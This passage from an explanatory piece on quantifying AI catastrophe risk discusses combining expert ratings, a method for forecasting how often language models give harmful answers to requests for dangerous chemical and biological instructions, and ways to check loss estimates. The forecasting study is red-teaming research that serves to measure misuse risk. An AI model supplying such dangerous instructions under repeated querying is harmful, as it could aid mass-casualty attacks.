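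Combining the risks is also difficult because they are not independent. For example, a biological weapon made with AI would fit at least two categories. If 18 of the risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, treating them as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one. Only 34 to 163 experts rated each risk, and the researchers describe the results as expert beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

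### Forecasting rare outputs

Extreme value theory works much better when researchers can produce as much data as they need. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it to predict how often language models would give harmful answers. They estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which can be tiny but nonzero. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to the highest probability in a much larger one.

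The method assumes that −ln p for the riskiest query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 10 has p = 1 in 100 million, and the riskiest in 100 has p = 1 in 10,000. This tenfold increase in queries halves −ln p, so each further tenfold increase should halve it again. The riskiest query in 1,000 should then have p = 1 in 100, and the riskiest in 10,000 should have p = 1 in 10.

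Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a curve fitted to every query in the sample. The forecasts depend on later queries resembling the test queries, so they could fail if attackers learn which requests work.

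A harmful answer is still several steps away from a death toll. If every attack began with such an answer, the rate of attacks that kill at least x people would be

harmful answers per year × share that lead to an attack × P(X ≥ x).

The method helps estimate only the first of these. The same instructions might lead to nothing, a failed experiment or a mass poisoning, so the probability that a model provides them contains no information about α.

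### How to check the estimates

| Method | What it can estimate | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | kinds of harm and trends in reporting | compare with compulsory reports for the same period |
| Shared insurance claims | distribution of insured losses | fit a tail to one year's losses and forecast the next year's |
| Imagined scenarios | rate and cost of events that someone has thought of | give two groups the same scenario; try the method on common software failures |
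| Tipping-point model | how a tail could arise | measure c and the damage in many simulated failures |
| Expert ratings | what experts believe | compare with what has happened by 2030 |
| Forecasts of rare outputs | probability of a harmful answer | run the larger sample |

Shared insurance claims, which Trout and colleagues recommend, are the most promising source for estimating an actual loss distribution. Analysts would need the full loss from each incident, because payouts stop at the policy limit. An α estimated at 0.7 from 50 losses above a threshold would have a standard error of about 0.1, small enough to suggest an infinite mean.

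But AI may change too quickly for insurers to collect 50 comparable losses. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, or 64-fold in two years. Recent incidents alone would include few large losses, and adding older ones would mean fitting the tail partly to losses from systems that companies may no longer use.
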